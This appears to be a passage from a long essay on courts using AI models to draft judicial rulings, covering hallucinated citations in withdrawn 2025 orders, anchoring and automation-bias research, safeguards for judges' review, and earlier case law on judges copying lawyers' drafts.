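Akdemir, Lim and colleagues describe a more general version of this idea in *AI-Judicial Simulation*. In their "simulated judgments" model, an LLM goes beyond research and administration and helps produce the judgment itself, while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control" and responsibility. Epistemic control presumably means that the judge decides what the court accepts as true and what counts as a good reason.

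A paper listed in NUS Law's *Accepted Papers* (2026) for a conference in Singapore in December 2026 discusses four kinds of objection, labelled technical, epistemic, procedural and legitimacy concerns. It examines which of these set genuine limits and which ones courts could meet through human oversight, institutional design and governance of the AI. The abstract does not give the answers, but the four objections differ in how easily a court could meet them.

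Objections based on technical errors, such as invented cases and misread documents, are the easiest to answer. Better models, linked sources and a second check all reduce these errors, but courts should not rely on suppliers' claims alone. According to Lawfare, researchers found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, despite claims that searching real databases would eliminate the problem. Those products are now old, but the gap between the claims and the results is a good reason to test current ones.

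The epistemic objection is that a judge cannot tell from a plausible draft whether its findings are right. In Hale's case, one remedy would be to have the model write two judgments, one for her and one for Orme, and require the judge to choose between them and explain why. The judge would then at least see that the file supports two accounts of the text message. Choosing properly would mean going back to the evidence, so this safeguard would use up some of the time the draft saved.

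The procedural objection, implied by New York's rule on expert advice, is that the parties may have no chance to respond to what the AI wrote. A court can address this by showing them the draft.

The legitimacy objection is the hardest to answer with better software. Kralik points out that California's constitution requires judges to be members of the bar or former judges, and that under its statutes judges "hear" cases and have a duty to decide them. Even a perfectly accurate model would not be the legally appointed judge. Defenders reply that the judge remains in charge, but that depends on how much the judge does with the draft. A more promising answer is to ask the parties for their consent.

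### A draft ruling that both sides can attack

Schwartz bases her proposal for discovery on consent. Discovery is the stage of an American case when each side must answer the other's questions and hand over documents. Lawyers argue over these requests one at a time, and a single motion can involve hundreds.

She suggests that the parties could agree to send such a dispute to an AI system she calls an "agentic referee". It would receive the complaint and everything a judge would normally read on the motion, and could not look for facts elsewhere. It would apply the law to each request and the objections to it, and propose a reasoned ruling. Both sides would see exactly what it produced and could object to any part. A judge would then decide the disputed points independently.

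Suppose a dismissed employee asks her former employer for sixty sets of documents and the employer resists them all. The AI proposes sixty rulings. The employee objects to two and the employer to four, so the judge decides six questions instead of sixty. Two lawyers, each with a strong motive to find mistakes, have checked the other fifty-four. A judge reviewing a draft alone lacks this adversarial check, and Schwartz argues that it may produce better rulings as well as faster ones.

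She would leave the most serious penalties, including those that end a case, to a human judge. Because an unrepresented person might not know what to object to, she would also limit the scheme to parties with lawyers of roughly equal capacity, which would exclude Brook.

Schwartz acknowledges two difficulties under California's rules. A judge who uses AI material must take "reasonable steps" to verify it. She argues that it could be enough to test the system beforehand, let both sides check its work and have a judge decide every objection. If the rule means that the judge must personally check all sixty rulings first, most of the saving disappears. The state's code of judicial ethics also forbids judges to give up "the responsibility personally to decide the matter". Schwartz replies that the parties can already agree to have a human referee decide a dispute, sometimes with more power than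 her AI would have. This is a fair answer to the objection that the judge must decide, but it is weaker against the objection that a person must decide, because the referee is a person.

No judge ever considers the fifty-four unchallenged rulings. The best defence of this is that the parties have in effect agreed to them, so nobody has decided them. Courts have long made orders by agreement without working out who would have won. If so, the order should describe those rulings as accepted by the parties, not as findings of the court.

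However, silence is weaker than ordinary agreement, because a lawyer may let a wrong ruling pass when objecting would cost more than the documents are worth. Some rulings also affect people who are not parties. If the employee wins access to her colleagues' personnel files, neither side may have any reason to protect the colleagues' privacy, so the judge ought to look at such rulings even if no one objects.

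Private arbitration already uses a related method. Schwartz reports that in 2026 the American Arbitration Association introduced a service in which AI analyses the parties' submissions and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review. Unlike parties who choose arbitration, though, a defendant in court usually has no choice about being there.

### How far the machine resembles a law clerk

Klapper calls Learned Hand an AI clerk, and the Los Angeles court defends it by pointing out that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with analysis and drafting. The comparison is only partly accurate.

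Judges choose and train their clerks. Kralik says he threw away the work of some research attorneys because he "didn't need a third bad brief", while others earned his trust. His last one learned his approach so well that she worked as an extension of it. A judge can ignore an AI tool or instruct it at length, but has much less say over the tool itself. Samantha Jessner, a judge in the pilot who chairs a judicial committee on technology, told the reporters she had only recently learned that the tool might be used outside civil cases, because judges do not see contract negotiations. A supplier can also change the underlying model, and a judge who had come to trust the old version would have to start again with the new one.

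An American federal clerk who owns shares in a party must stay out of the case. A language model owns no shares, and Ehrlich reasonably counts this as an advantage. But its developers have interests and get sued. A court hearing a claim against Google would need to consider whether a draft produced partly by Google's model is suitable, even if nobody at Google had influenced the draft.

A judge can ask a clerk why her draft leaves out a case that the defendant relied on. If she says she read it and thought it was about something else, the judge can argue with her. People do not always know their own reasons, but she did the work and can remember doing it. An AI system will also answer, often helpfully, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe what led it to omit the case. Links to sources do not solve this, because they show where a statement came from, not why the system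 preferred one argument to another.

Clerks can also notice what nobody asked them about, as Schlegel's clerk did when she saw that his case was moot. A model that reads the whole file may do this too, as in Brook's case, but a court would have to design and instruct it to look beyond the task. Ehrlich makes a related point about conscience, which is that a clerk who thinks a correct draft would have a cruel result can tell the judge.

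AI has a clear advantage in speed, since it can analyse a motion in minutes. It could also help judges who have no assistants. Mehmood and colleagues describe Pakistan's trial courts as having weak support for research and drafting and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, against 30 in England and Wales. A judge there must choose between a machine and no assistant at all. The Los Angeles pilot is somewhat expensive, at about $52,000 for each of the six judges, but their research attorneys use it too, and the cost per judge would probably fall if hundreds more judges used it.

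The strongest argument for the tool is that courts can test it for bias. Klapper does not claim that his product is unbiased. "I'm saying we can test it," he told the reporters, and he sees this as its advantage over humans. A court could run a thousand old motions through the tool, then run them again with only the parties' names changed, and see whether the rulings differed. Nobody could do this with a clerk, who would remember the first set. But such a test helps litigants only if somebody runs it and publishes the results.

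Testing matters more because many judges might share one tool. A clerk's misunderstanding of a leading case affects one judge's rulings, while the same error in a shared model could affect a whole court. Klapper hopes that people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. Kralik answers that trial judges who take different views of a new problem help appeal courts find the right rule, and this would happen less if they all started from the same draft.

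### Whether judges should have signed clerks' drafts

Even if AI closely resembles a law clerk, that would justify AI drafting only if judges were right to sign their clerks' drafts. According to Ehrlich, Justice Horace Gray of the U.S. Supreme Court paid the first law clerk out of his own pocket, and Congress began to fund clerks in 1886. Clerks started as little more than stenographers, then became researchers and finally drafters. Most other courts followed as caseloads rose from the 1960s to the 1980s. Ehrlich says the profession adapted to 140 years of this help without a crisis.

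A sceptic can reply that courts let clerks draft because they were busy, and that the absence of a crisis shows only that lawyers got used to it. On this view, a judge who signed a clerk's opinion after a quick look in 1985 was abdicating, and the practice does not excuse doing the same with a machine. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, has the same worry about drafts by clerks and by AI, since he thinks a clerk's proposed ruling already sways the judge.

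Many judges discuss the case with the clerk and say which way it should go before the clerk writes the draft. This decide-first drafting does not support a practice in which the judge receives a draft before forming a view.

Ehrlich describes the closest precedent for draft-first use from his own experience. A division of the California Court of Appeal in Riverside sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal, a month or two before oral argument. He has heard its judges discuss "what the tentative says" as though its author were not in the room, probably, he thinks, because a research attorney wrote most or all of it. Ehrlich loves the process because he can tell the judges exactly where the draft is wrong before it becomes final, though a sceptic might say the court is reviewing its own staff's decision.

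He imagines a court that one day tells lawyers its AI has proposed a result and asks them what the analysis got wrong. That court would use the draft as Schwartz would, with both sides free to attack it. The Los Angeles rule requires less, since a judge can meet it by reviewing and editing the draft without the lawyers' input. Whether that is enough depends on how well judges find mistakes in a draft written by another person or an AI.

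## Whether judges' review of a machine draft works

A judge who reviews a machine's draft can fail in three ways. The judge may miss an error that anyone with a law library could have found, or may find every such error and still accept an outcome he or she would not have reached alone. After years of reviewing drafts instead of writing judgments, the judge may also no longer do either well. Courts have mostly guarded against missed errors, which have embarrassed them in public. The usual precautions do little to limit the draft's influence on the judge's decision or to prevent the loss of skill.

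### Two orders withdrawn in July 2025

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued rulings that contained invented material. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. On 22 July, the losing side's lawyers in each case listed errors in the ruling, and the judge removed it from the public file the next day.

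Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later asked both judges whether AI was responsible. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) replied in October in letters to the director of the federal courts' administrative office. Their letters give a fairly full picture of what happened when read with the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of errors in *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* and Robinson's (2026) account in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*.

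| | Neals, opinion of 30 June | Wingate, order of 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law-school intern, against the judge's spoken policy | A law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, as a "foundational drafting assistant" |
| What was wrong | Quotations that do not appear in the decisions cited; inaccurate quotations from the defendants; motions to dismiss reported as denied when the courts had granted them | Eleven plaintiffs who were not parties; two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles; four phrases that are not in the statute; declarations from four people who do not appear in the record; a non-existent case |
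| What staff skipped | Several levels of review, including citation checks | Several levels of review, including citation checks |
| What the judge changed | Put his ban on generative AI in writing and tightened review | A second clerk reviews every draft before the judge gets it; staff attach a printout of every cited case |

Both judges said their staff had filed an early draft by mistake. If so, review did not fail in these cases, because nobody reviewed the drafts. heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments* points out that neither judge explained why.

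In a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, Bruce Green, who directs Fordham University's law and ethics center, asked sceptically whether it was "just an incredible coincidence" that two accidentally released drafts both misused AI. A partly innocent explanation is that a competent clerk's early draft looks much like a finished order, so nobody outside the judge's chambers would notice its early release, whereas people do notice errors like eleven invented plaintiffs. But if that explains the coincidence, judges' staff may be releasing unreviewed drafts more often than anyone knew.

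In late August Neals filed a corrected opinion and again refused to dismiss the suit, as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reported. The lawyer who found the errors had told him that CorMedix was not asking him to reconsider, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The corrected opinion doesn't show whether the invented material never affected the result or whether Neals found it hard to change a result he had already announced.

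### Errors that survived a reader

Wingate's corrected order is better evidence about review, because whoever prepared it knew that the original was unreliable. It left out the invented parties but still cited a non-existent federal appeal court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Arrington (2026) writes in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the appeal judges found this at oral argument. The news site Mississippi Today had already questioned the citation in July 2025, and Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025) mentioned a non-existent case that October.

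The state's motion complained about the parties, the misquoted statute, the unsupported facts and the four unknown people. The Senate committee's summary of those complaints does not mention *Cousins*. Whoever corrected the order seems to have addressed only what the motion raised, as people usually do when given a list of mistakes.

In his letter, Wingate distinguished a failure to confirm certain information from "errors in core legal reasoning". The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Mississippi, was not persuaded, and on 22 October 2026 it cancelled his later injunction against the law and sent the case to another judge. The appeal judges accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the governing law. They considered the reasoning bad but could not say whether it came from the judge or the AI.

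An Oklahoma state judge made a similar mistake himself, rather than through a clerk or an intern. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that he told an investigator he had used ChatGPT for research, and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases. Geo News (2026), citing a Reuters report on a prosecutor's letter, dates his admission to September 2026. Extra staff review would have helped only if someone else had checked the judge's own research.

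In Georgia, a prosecutor gave the judge a proposed order that cited invented cases. The trial court apparently copied from it when it refused a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder. Chief Justice Nels Peterson counted at least five citations to non-existent cases and five more to cases that did not support the point, including three invented quotations (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026)). The prosecutor said that the court's order differed from hers. The court's order was 33 pages long and hers was 37, so somebody probably edited the draft without looking up the cases. The Georgia Supreme Court cancelled the order in May 2026 and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors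 in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

### Why an invented passage is harder to catch than an invented case

Chandrachud warns that an invented paragraph in a real judgment survives a casual check. This follows from how people check citations. A clerk who looks up a non-existent case's citation in a legal database finds nothing or a different case. Wingate's new rule should therefore prevent another *Cousins*, since nobody can print a non-existent case.

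When a draft cites a real case but invents the passage it quotes, the case appears in the database with the right name, court and year, and later courts may have approved it. The link in the draft works, and the attached printout of the decision can reassure the judge. Somebody has to search the decision for the quoted words to find the error. Software can do this well because it only has to compare two pieces of text.

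Paraphrases are harder to check because there are no quoted words to search for. When Neals's opinion reported that courts had denied motions they had granted, a reader had to find the end of each decision and understand it to catch the error. Some misstatements are subtler still. In Hale's case, a draft might cite a real decision for the rule that a customer can give up a deadline in a casual message, when the decision also requires the builder to have relied on the message. Everything the draft said about the decision would be true, but it would omit the condition that Orme had to prove.

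Stephen Gillers, a scholar of legal ethics, said in the same press report as Green that judges should read every case they cite, whether it came from AI or a clerk. This is a good rule, but following it takes up much of the time that the draft saves. Salahuddin Ahmed, a Pakistani barrister who told Geo News about a judgment whose cited precedents were all fictitious, said that a person typically needs four or five hours to draft a judgment and AI needs a few minutes. If an AI draft cites twenty cases, reading each for fifteen minutes would take the judge five hours.

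A court could have a second AI model compare each statement in a draft with its source. This would be worth doing, although Neals and Wingate both said that their citation-checking tools already contained AI and that clerks had to verify the tools' work. It also wouldn't catch a draft that describes every source correctly but reaches a result the judge would not have reached.

### The draft as a reference point

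Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that a clerk's proposed ruling "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position. A Los Angeles judge outside the Learned Hand pilot, who spoke anonymously, said that a draft becomes "your reference point" even if you do not adopt it.

Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, extended this worry to everything a judge reads before deciding. In a 2026 lecture reported by The Justice Gap, she said that judicial independence requires freedom from "hidden dependencies that shape the answer before the judge has fully reasoned". She expects standardised prompts and summaries to lead gradually to standardised outcomes. On her view, a judge who refuses AI drafts but reads AI summaries is only partly protected, because a summary that leaves out Brook's last sentence also points towards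 an answer.

Psychologists call the pull of a first proposed answer anchoring, and they have measured it in judges. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich surveyed 167 American federal magistrate judges. One question described a serious injury and asked how much the judge would award. Some judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the claim as worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of case in federal court. The motion was hopeless and nearly all of them rejected it. They still awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who had not seen the motion. This supports the anonymous judge's fear that rejecting a proposal does not remove its influence.

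Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found a similar effect in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). They asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter after throwing dice to determine the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice. Participants who threw a low number gave an average sentence of about five months, compared with about eight for those who threw a high number, although they knew the number came from dice.

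Both experiments concern amounts on a scale, which an anchor can shift slightly, so they are most relevant when an AI draft proposes damages or a prison term. An anchor can less easily change a yes-or-no finding, such as whether "no rush" referred to the guttering. The participants also worked from short written scenarios, without the days of evidence and argument that a trial judge hears.

Better recent evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors, comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested classifications that supposedly came from AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly and the least experienced about 80%. When it was wrong, those figures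 fell to about 46% and 20%, so experience helped considerably but did not remove the bias.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received computer-generated risk scores in randomly chosen bail cases. The scores had little overall effect on the decisions, which suggests that judges do not simply follow machines. This finding may not apply to AI drafts, however. A risk score is a single number in a kind of case that a bail judge handles every day, while an AI draft includes an argument for its result and is ready to sign.

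None of the American, German or medical experiments gave a judge a reasoned draft judgment to review, so their percentages should not be applied to courts. But the experiments do make it unsafe to assume that experienced professionals can set aside a proposed answer just because they know they should.

### Why an unbiased reviewer can still be led

A stronger argument for Hochman's worry does not depend on psychology. A judge who reviews a draft naturally asks whether anything is wrong with it, while a judge who decides a case asks who should win. The two questions lead to the same result in an easy case, where a draft for the wrong party contains a mistake, but they can lead to different results in a close one.

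Hale's case is close, so a careful judge who changed only what was wrong would have approved either of the two machine-written paragraphs. The winner would have depended on which one the model produced, even though the judge made no error and showed no bias.

Suppose a court makes 1,000 contested rulings a year, and in 200 of them a sound judgment could go either way. If its judges correct every faulty draft and approve every sound one, the model's draft determines the outcome of those 200 rulings. Better proofreading or a more accurate model would not change that number, because those drafts contain nothing to correct.

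Defenders of draft-first use can rightly reply that proper review includes asking who should win. A judge who puts the draft aside, works through the evidence and reaches an independent view has met the objection, but has also done most of the work of deciding the case from the beginning. The reply also depends on whether judges review this way at the end of the week with many drafts waiting, and a rule requiring them to "review and edit" does not require them to reach an independent view.

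### What models have got wrong in written answers

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested whether language models could pass the entrance exam for the Polish tribunal that decides disputes over government contracts. Poland's Public Procurement Office, which supports the tribunal, helped with the study. Candidates take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a case study. The study tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model called Bielik, and connected them to a legal database in some of the tests. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. Their faults included invented material, wrongly cited provisions and weak logic.

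This result is out of date, since much stronger models have replaced all three. The researchers also had language models mark the answers, and the marks often differed from those of the official examiners. That finding may remain relevant for longer. A court that relied on a second model to review the first model's judgments would need to check that the second model's assessments matched those of experienced judges.

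In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) tested models on the exam for lawyers who want to file cases in the Supreme Court of India. Five qualified lawyers marked the answers without knowing which came from a machine. Across three exam papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 203 marks and the year's best human candidate about 228. The same model beat the average scores of top candidates on all four multiple-choice exams in the study.

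The models were compared with the best candidate in a national exam, which is a high standard, and they had no access to a database. The exam also tests lawyers rather than judges. But the markers' complaints are relevant to reviewing a judgment. Models sometimes left out the controlling precedent. They cited real cases without explaining why they mattered, or relied on general phrases such as "the principles of natural justice". They were weakest on procedure. An early trial of the separate drafting paper went so badly that the examiner declined to mark it.

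These models are also out of date. Comparable tests of the models available to courts in late 2026 are hard to find, so the 2025 scores can't be taken to describe current tools. Current models probably invent fewer cases, and software can catch many of those they do invent. Omissions may also be rarer, but, as Williams points out, reading the draft does not reveal them. So as drafts improve, a larger share of the remaining errors may be the kind that review is worst at finding. A judge who has found nothing wrong in sixty drafts also has less reason to read the next one closely.

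### A tilt that no single draft reveals

A model's drafts may consistently lean in one direction even if none contains an identifiable error. Rodriguez suspected something like this when Merlin's draft used the plaintiffs' legal test, perhaps because they had filed more briefs. A judge should be open to a good argument but should not favor an advocate for being better paid.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far advocates sway a model. They used fifteen appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Because competent judges had reached opposite conclusions, neither answer could count as simply wrong. Some models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of varying quality for each side. Others acted as judges and decided each case from the facts and the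 competing arguments. Suttle and Lillis recorded how often a decision changed with the quality of the advocate, and whether the order of the arguments mattered.

They also tried to separate the legal content of an argument from its wording, because a judge might welcome a model that responds to stronger legal points but should worry about one that is swayed by confident prose. Earlier research they cite found that larger models and models trained to reason were harder to persuade, which suggests that newer tools may be less easily swayed. It also found that models were easier to persuade on subjective questions than on factual ones, and contested judgments contain many subjective questions.

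Posner and Saran found a different kind of bias in GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). They gave the model an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment used an invented appeal in a war-crimes case and varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges, while precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o did the opposite, and instructions to behave more like a human judge made little difference.

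Many lawyers would say that the model behaved better, since judges are supposed to follow precedent. Ehrlich, who wants judges with a conscience, might find its behavior worrying. Either way, a reviewing judge could not have detected this tendency by reading a draft, because a draft that follows precedent and does not mention the defendant's circumstances looks like a sound judgment. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might behave differently.

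Even careful review of individual drafts won't reveal a model's bias towards one side, because the bias shows up only across many cases. Suppose human judges split evenly between landlords and tenants in close disputes, and a model favours landlords in 60% of them. By a standard calculation, a court would need about 200 such cases for a good chance of detecting the difference. A single judge might take years to see that many, so the court or an outside researcher would have to look for the bias.

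### Losing the skill to check

Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, is more worried about the reviewers than about the drafts. He told a conference on AI and the legal profession that the greater long-term danger is that people gradually lose the ability to tell when a machine is wrong (Legal Cheek's *The hidden cost of AI efficiency*). He said junior lawyers learn which cases matter by reading fifty of them, and learn to write by having someone more experienced criticise their notes in detail. If firms give this work to AI, they may save money now but later have few senior lawyers who can check what it produces. He suggested that some lawyers may have to train without AI.

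Sales was talking about lawyers, but courts recruit judges from among them. In England, lawyers usually practise for many years before becoming judges, so those who start their careers with AI in the 2020s may not reach the bench in large numbers until the 2040s. The effect could come sooner in American chambers, where recent graduates work as clerks and would check drafts of a kind they had rarely written.

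He offered no data, and direct evidence about judges is lacking. The best-known evidence comes from another profession. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

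This study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from weighing evidence. The result should still concern courts, because the doctors were experienced and their skill apparently declined within months. If something similar happens to judges, a pilot scheme could look successful because its first reviewers learned their skills before the tool arrived.

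Judges may need regular practice at writing arguments to assess other people's well. Appeal judges review other people's reasons all the time, but most spent decades writing their own arguments first. Some skills can be lost without harm, such as searching printed case digests quickly, which few lawyers can still do. Judges could also become better at reviewing as they do more of it, and every lawyer will need some skill with AI tools.

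### Matching the safeguard to the failure

In his letter, Wingate presented a second clerk and printouts as the remedy. These are sensible measures, but they address only errors that someone can check against a source. Courts have rarely measured how effective such safeguards are, so any comparison has to rest mainly on how each one works.

| Safeguard | Checkable errors | Pull of the proposed outcome | Loss of skill |
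|---|---|---|---|
| A second clerk reviews the draft, with cited cases attached | Should catch invented cases; catches invented passages only if somebody reads the cases | No direct help | Gives the clerk practice, but not the judge |
| Software compares quotations and citations with their sources | Good for invented cases and quotations; weaker on paraphrases and omissions | No help, and a clean report may reassure too much | No help |
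| The judge records answers before seeing a draft | Makes departures from those answers easier to spot | Strong, if the judge has not already seen an AI recommendation | Keeps the judge deciding, though not writing |
| The model drafts a judgment for each side | Doubles the text to check | Some help, because the judge has to choose | Little help |
| The parties can object before the draft becomes final | Strong when both sides have capable lawyers | Some help, though the judge may already favour the draft | No help |
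| Judges write some judgments without AI | Helps only in those cases | Helps only in those cases | Probably the strongest |

The top two rows list the safeguards that take the least effort, which are the ones courts adopt after a scandal. Neals's ban works differently, because if his staff obey it, no AI draft exists to influence anyone. But he had already banned AI when his intern used ChatGPT, and somebody still has to check that people follow a written ban. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 merely urges caution about delegating decisions to AI, and "extreme caution" on new legal questions, according to heise online.

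Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. A court using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would cover a tool that helps judges apply the law to the facts of a case. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for such tools, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

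The duty is useful but limited. A judge can always override a draft, and knowing about a bias does not reliably prevent it. The participants in the German experiment could see that their number came from a dice throw, and it still influenced them. Requiring judges to reach a view before seeing the machine's proposal would protect their independence more than a warning on the screen, but the Act does not require this.

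A court could test how well its judges review drafts by planting mistakes in drafts for old cases, such as an invented quotation, a misreported outcome or an omitted argument, and counting how many the judges find. Airport security managers test their staff in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

The court could measure how much a draft's proposed outcome sways judges by giving old, closely balanced motions to judges who had not seen them. Half the judges, chosen at random, would receive a sound draft for the claimant, and the other half a sound draft for the defendant. If 70% ruled for the claimant after reading the draft for the claimant and 45% did so after reading the draft for the defendant, the 25-point difference would be the effect of which draft they read. Los Angeles already tests its software on motions that its judges have decided, so it would need only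 a second set of drafts and willing judges.

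## What courts held about copied judgments before AI

An appeal court that suspects a judge of signing a draft without thinking about the case cannot normally ask the judge. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this rule in its last decision on the Kansas City stockyards (1941). Lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the record, and the Court said they should never have done so, just as nobody may question a judge in that way. An appeal court therefore has to infer from the judgment and the surrounding circumstances whether the judge considered the case.

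Courts had to make this inference long before AI, because some judges copied their reasons from the winning side's lawyers. Leading decisions from the United States, England and Canada show when an appeal court will accept copied reasons as the judge's own.

### Findings drafted by the winner's lawyer

The US Supreme Court considered a sex discrimination claim in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, had applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme, but a committee of four men and one woman chose a younger man. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum that announced she had won and gave his essential findings. He asked her lawyer to write fuller findings consistent with the memorandum. The city objected to the draft at length, and her lawyer replied before the judge issued his final version.

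A federal appeal court disapproved of this procedure and therefore examined the findings more closely, then ruled for the city. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It agreed that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate when they write the findings. But it held that findings remain the court's own even if the judge adopts them word for word, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

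The Court did not say what percentage the judge had copied, but he had not copied everything. It noted that he had supplied the framework, the city had been able to respond, and his final findings differed considerably from the lawyer's draft on the crucial points. It therefore saw no reason to doubt that the findings were his own conclusions. It did not consider how the procedure would look to an outsider.

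*Anderson* also requires an appeal court to accept the trial judge's choice between two views of the evidence when the evidence permits both. The two machine-written paragraphs in Hale's case express two such views, so an American appeal court would have to uphold either one, on the assumption that a judge had chosen it. If the judge had merely signed whichever paragraph the model produced, the rule would protect a view that no judge had chosen.

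The Court had gone further in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* (1964), where the trial judge told the winning lawyers to write the findings and adopted all 130 of them. It disliked the practice but treated the findings as formally his, even though they did not come from his own thinking. This is hard to reconcile with the 1936 *Morgan* decision, which required an official to have considered the evidence before courts would defer to his findings. The decisions probably differ because the judge in *El Paso* had presided over the case, while the Secretary in *Morgan* had allegedly ignored the evidence. A judge who rules on written papers after reading only an AI draft is closer to the Secretary.

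*Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a death-penalty case, suggests where American courts may stop tolerating copied findings. Prosecutors had drafted findings for the state judge without the defence's involvement, and the judge adopted them word for word. One finding excused the trial lawyers for not investigating Jefferson's possible brain injuries because a psychologist had supposedly advised that an examination would be a waste of time. Faegre Drinker (2010) reports that the psychologist denied giving this advice. The Supreme Court sent the case back, noting that it had never decided whether a judge may lawfully copy findings when the judge privately asks one side for them, when the other side cannot respond, or when the findings themselves suggest that the judge may not have read them.

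### A judgment with the barrister's name in the file

In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), IG Markets sued a father and son from Dublin in the English courts over large debts they had run up trading contracts for differences, which are bets on price movements. After a couple of days of evidence, the barristers on both sides filed written closing submissions. Judge Simon Brown took IG's submissions, kept the headings and structure, made small changes and issued the result as his judgment. Further or Alternatively's *Do easy cases make bad law?* (2013), a legal blog post, recounts that the judgment file's properties still named IG's barrister as the author.

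The Crinions calculated that about 94% of the judgment's wording was the barrister's, and Lord Justice Underhill, in the Court of Appeal, was inclined to agree. Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013) reports their complaint that the judgment gave the impression that the judge had abdicated his core responsibility to think for himself. They did not challenge the findings about the debt. The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* reports their argument that nobody could know whether the judge had thought independently, so the impression had to count.

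Underhill accepted that a judge may make extensive use of one side's submissions, even for the reasons that decide the case, if the judge acknowledges the source. But the judge must also make clear that he or she has fully considered the other side's arguments and exercised independent judgment, according to the summary in New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013). Underhill therefore looked for signs that Brown had properly addressed the Crinions' case and, "not without some hesitation", found enough in the little that Brown had added. The court unanimously dismissed the appeal.

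The judges were much harsher about appearances. Underhill called the method "thoroughly bad practice" and the judgment seriously defective. He agreed that it was likely to suggest that Brown had not considered both cases even-handedly. Sir Stephen Sedley added that such copying reflects poorly on the administration of justice even when the copied text expresses what the judge really thought. He also observed that information technology had made copying tempting and easy to prove.

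*Further or Alternatively* finds the result odd. If Brown's 6% was enough, other judges could save a lot of time by doing the same, and if it was not, the court should have set the judgment aside. The post suggests that the court was lenient because the case was easy. Underhill had seen nothing to make him think the Crinions ever had a real defence. The leniency is understandable, but it makes *Crinion* weaker authority for cases that either side could have won.

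### Copying 321 paragraphs out of 368

Eric Cojocaru suffered permanent brain damage when his mother's uterus ruptured in a Vancouver hospital before his birth. The family sued three doctors, a nurse and the hospital. The trial judge found all five liable and awarded about $4 million. He took 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs, about 87%, from the family's closing submissions without acknowledging it.

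The British Columbia Court of Appeal voted two to one to order a new trial. The majority treated the form of the reasons as strong evidence in itself that the judge had not reached his own conclusions. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). Chief Justice McLachlin described judicial copying as "a longstanding and accepted practice", but said courts should usually discourage extensive copying and failure to name the source.

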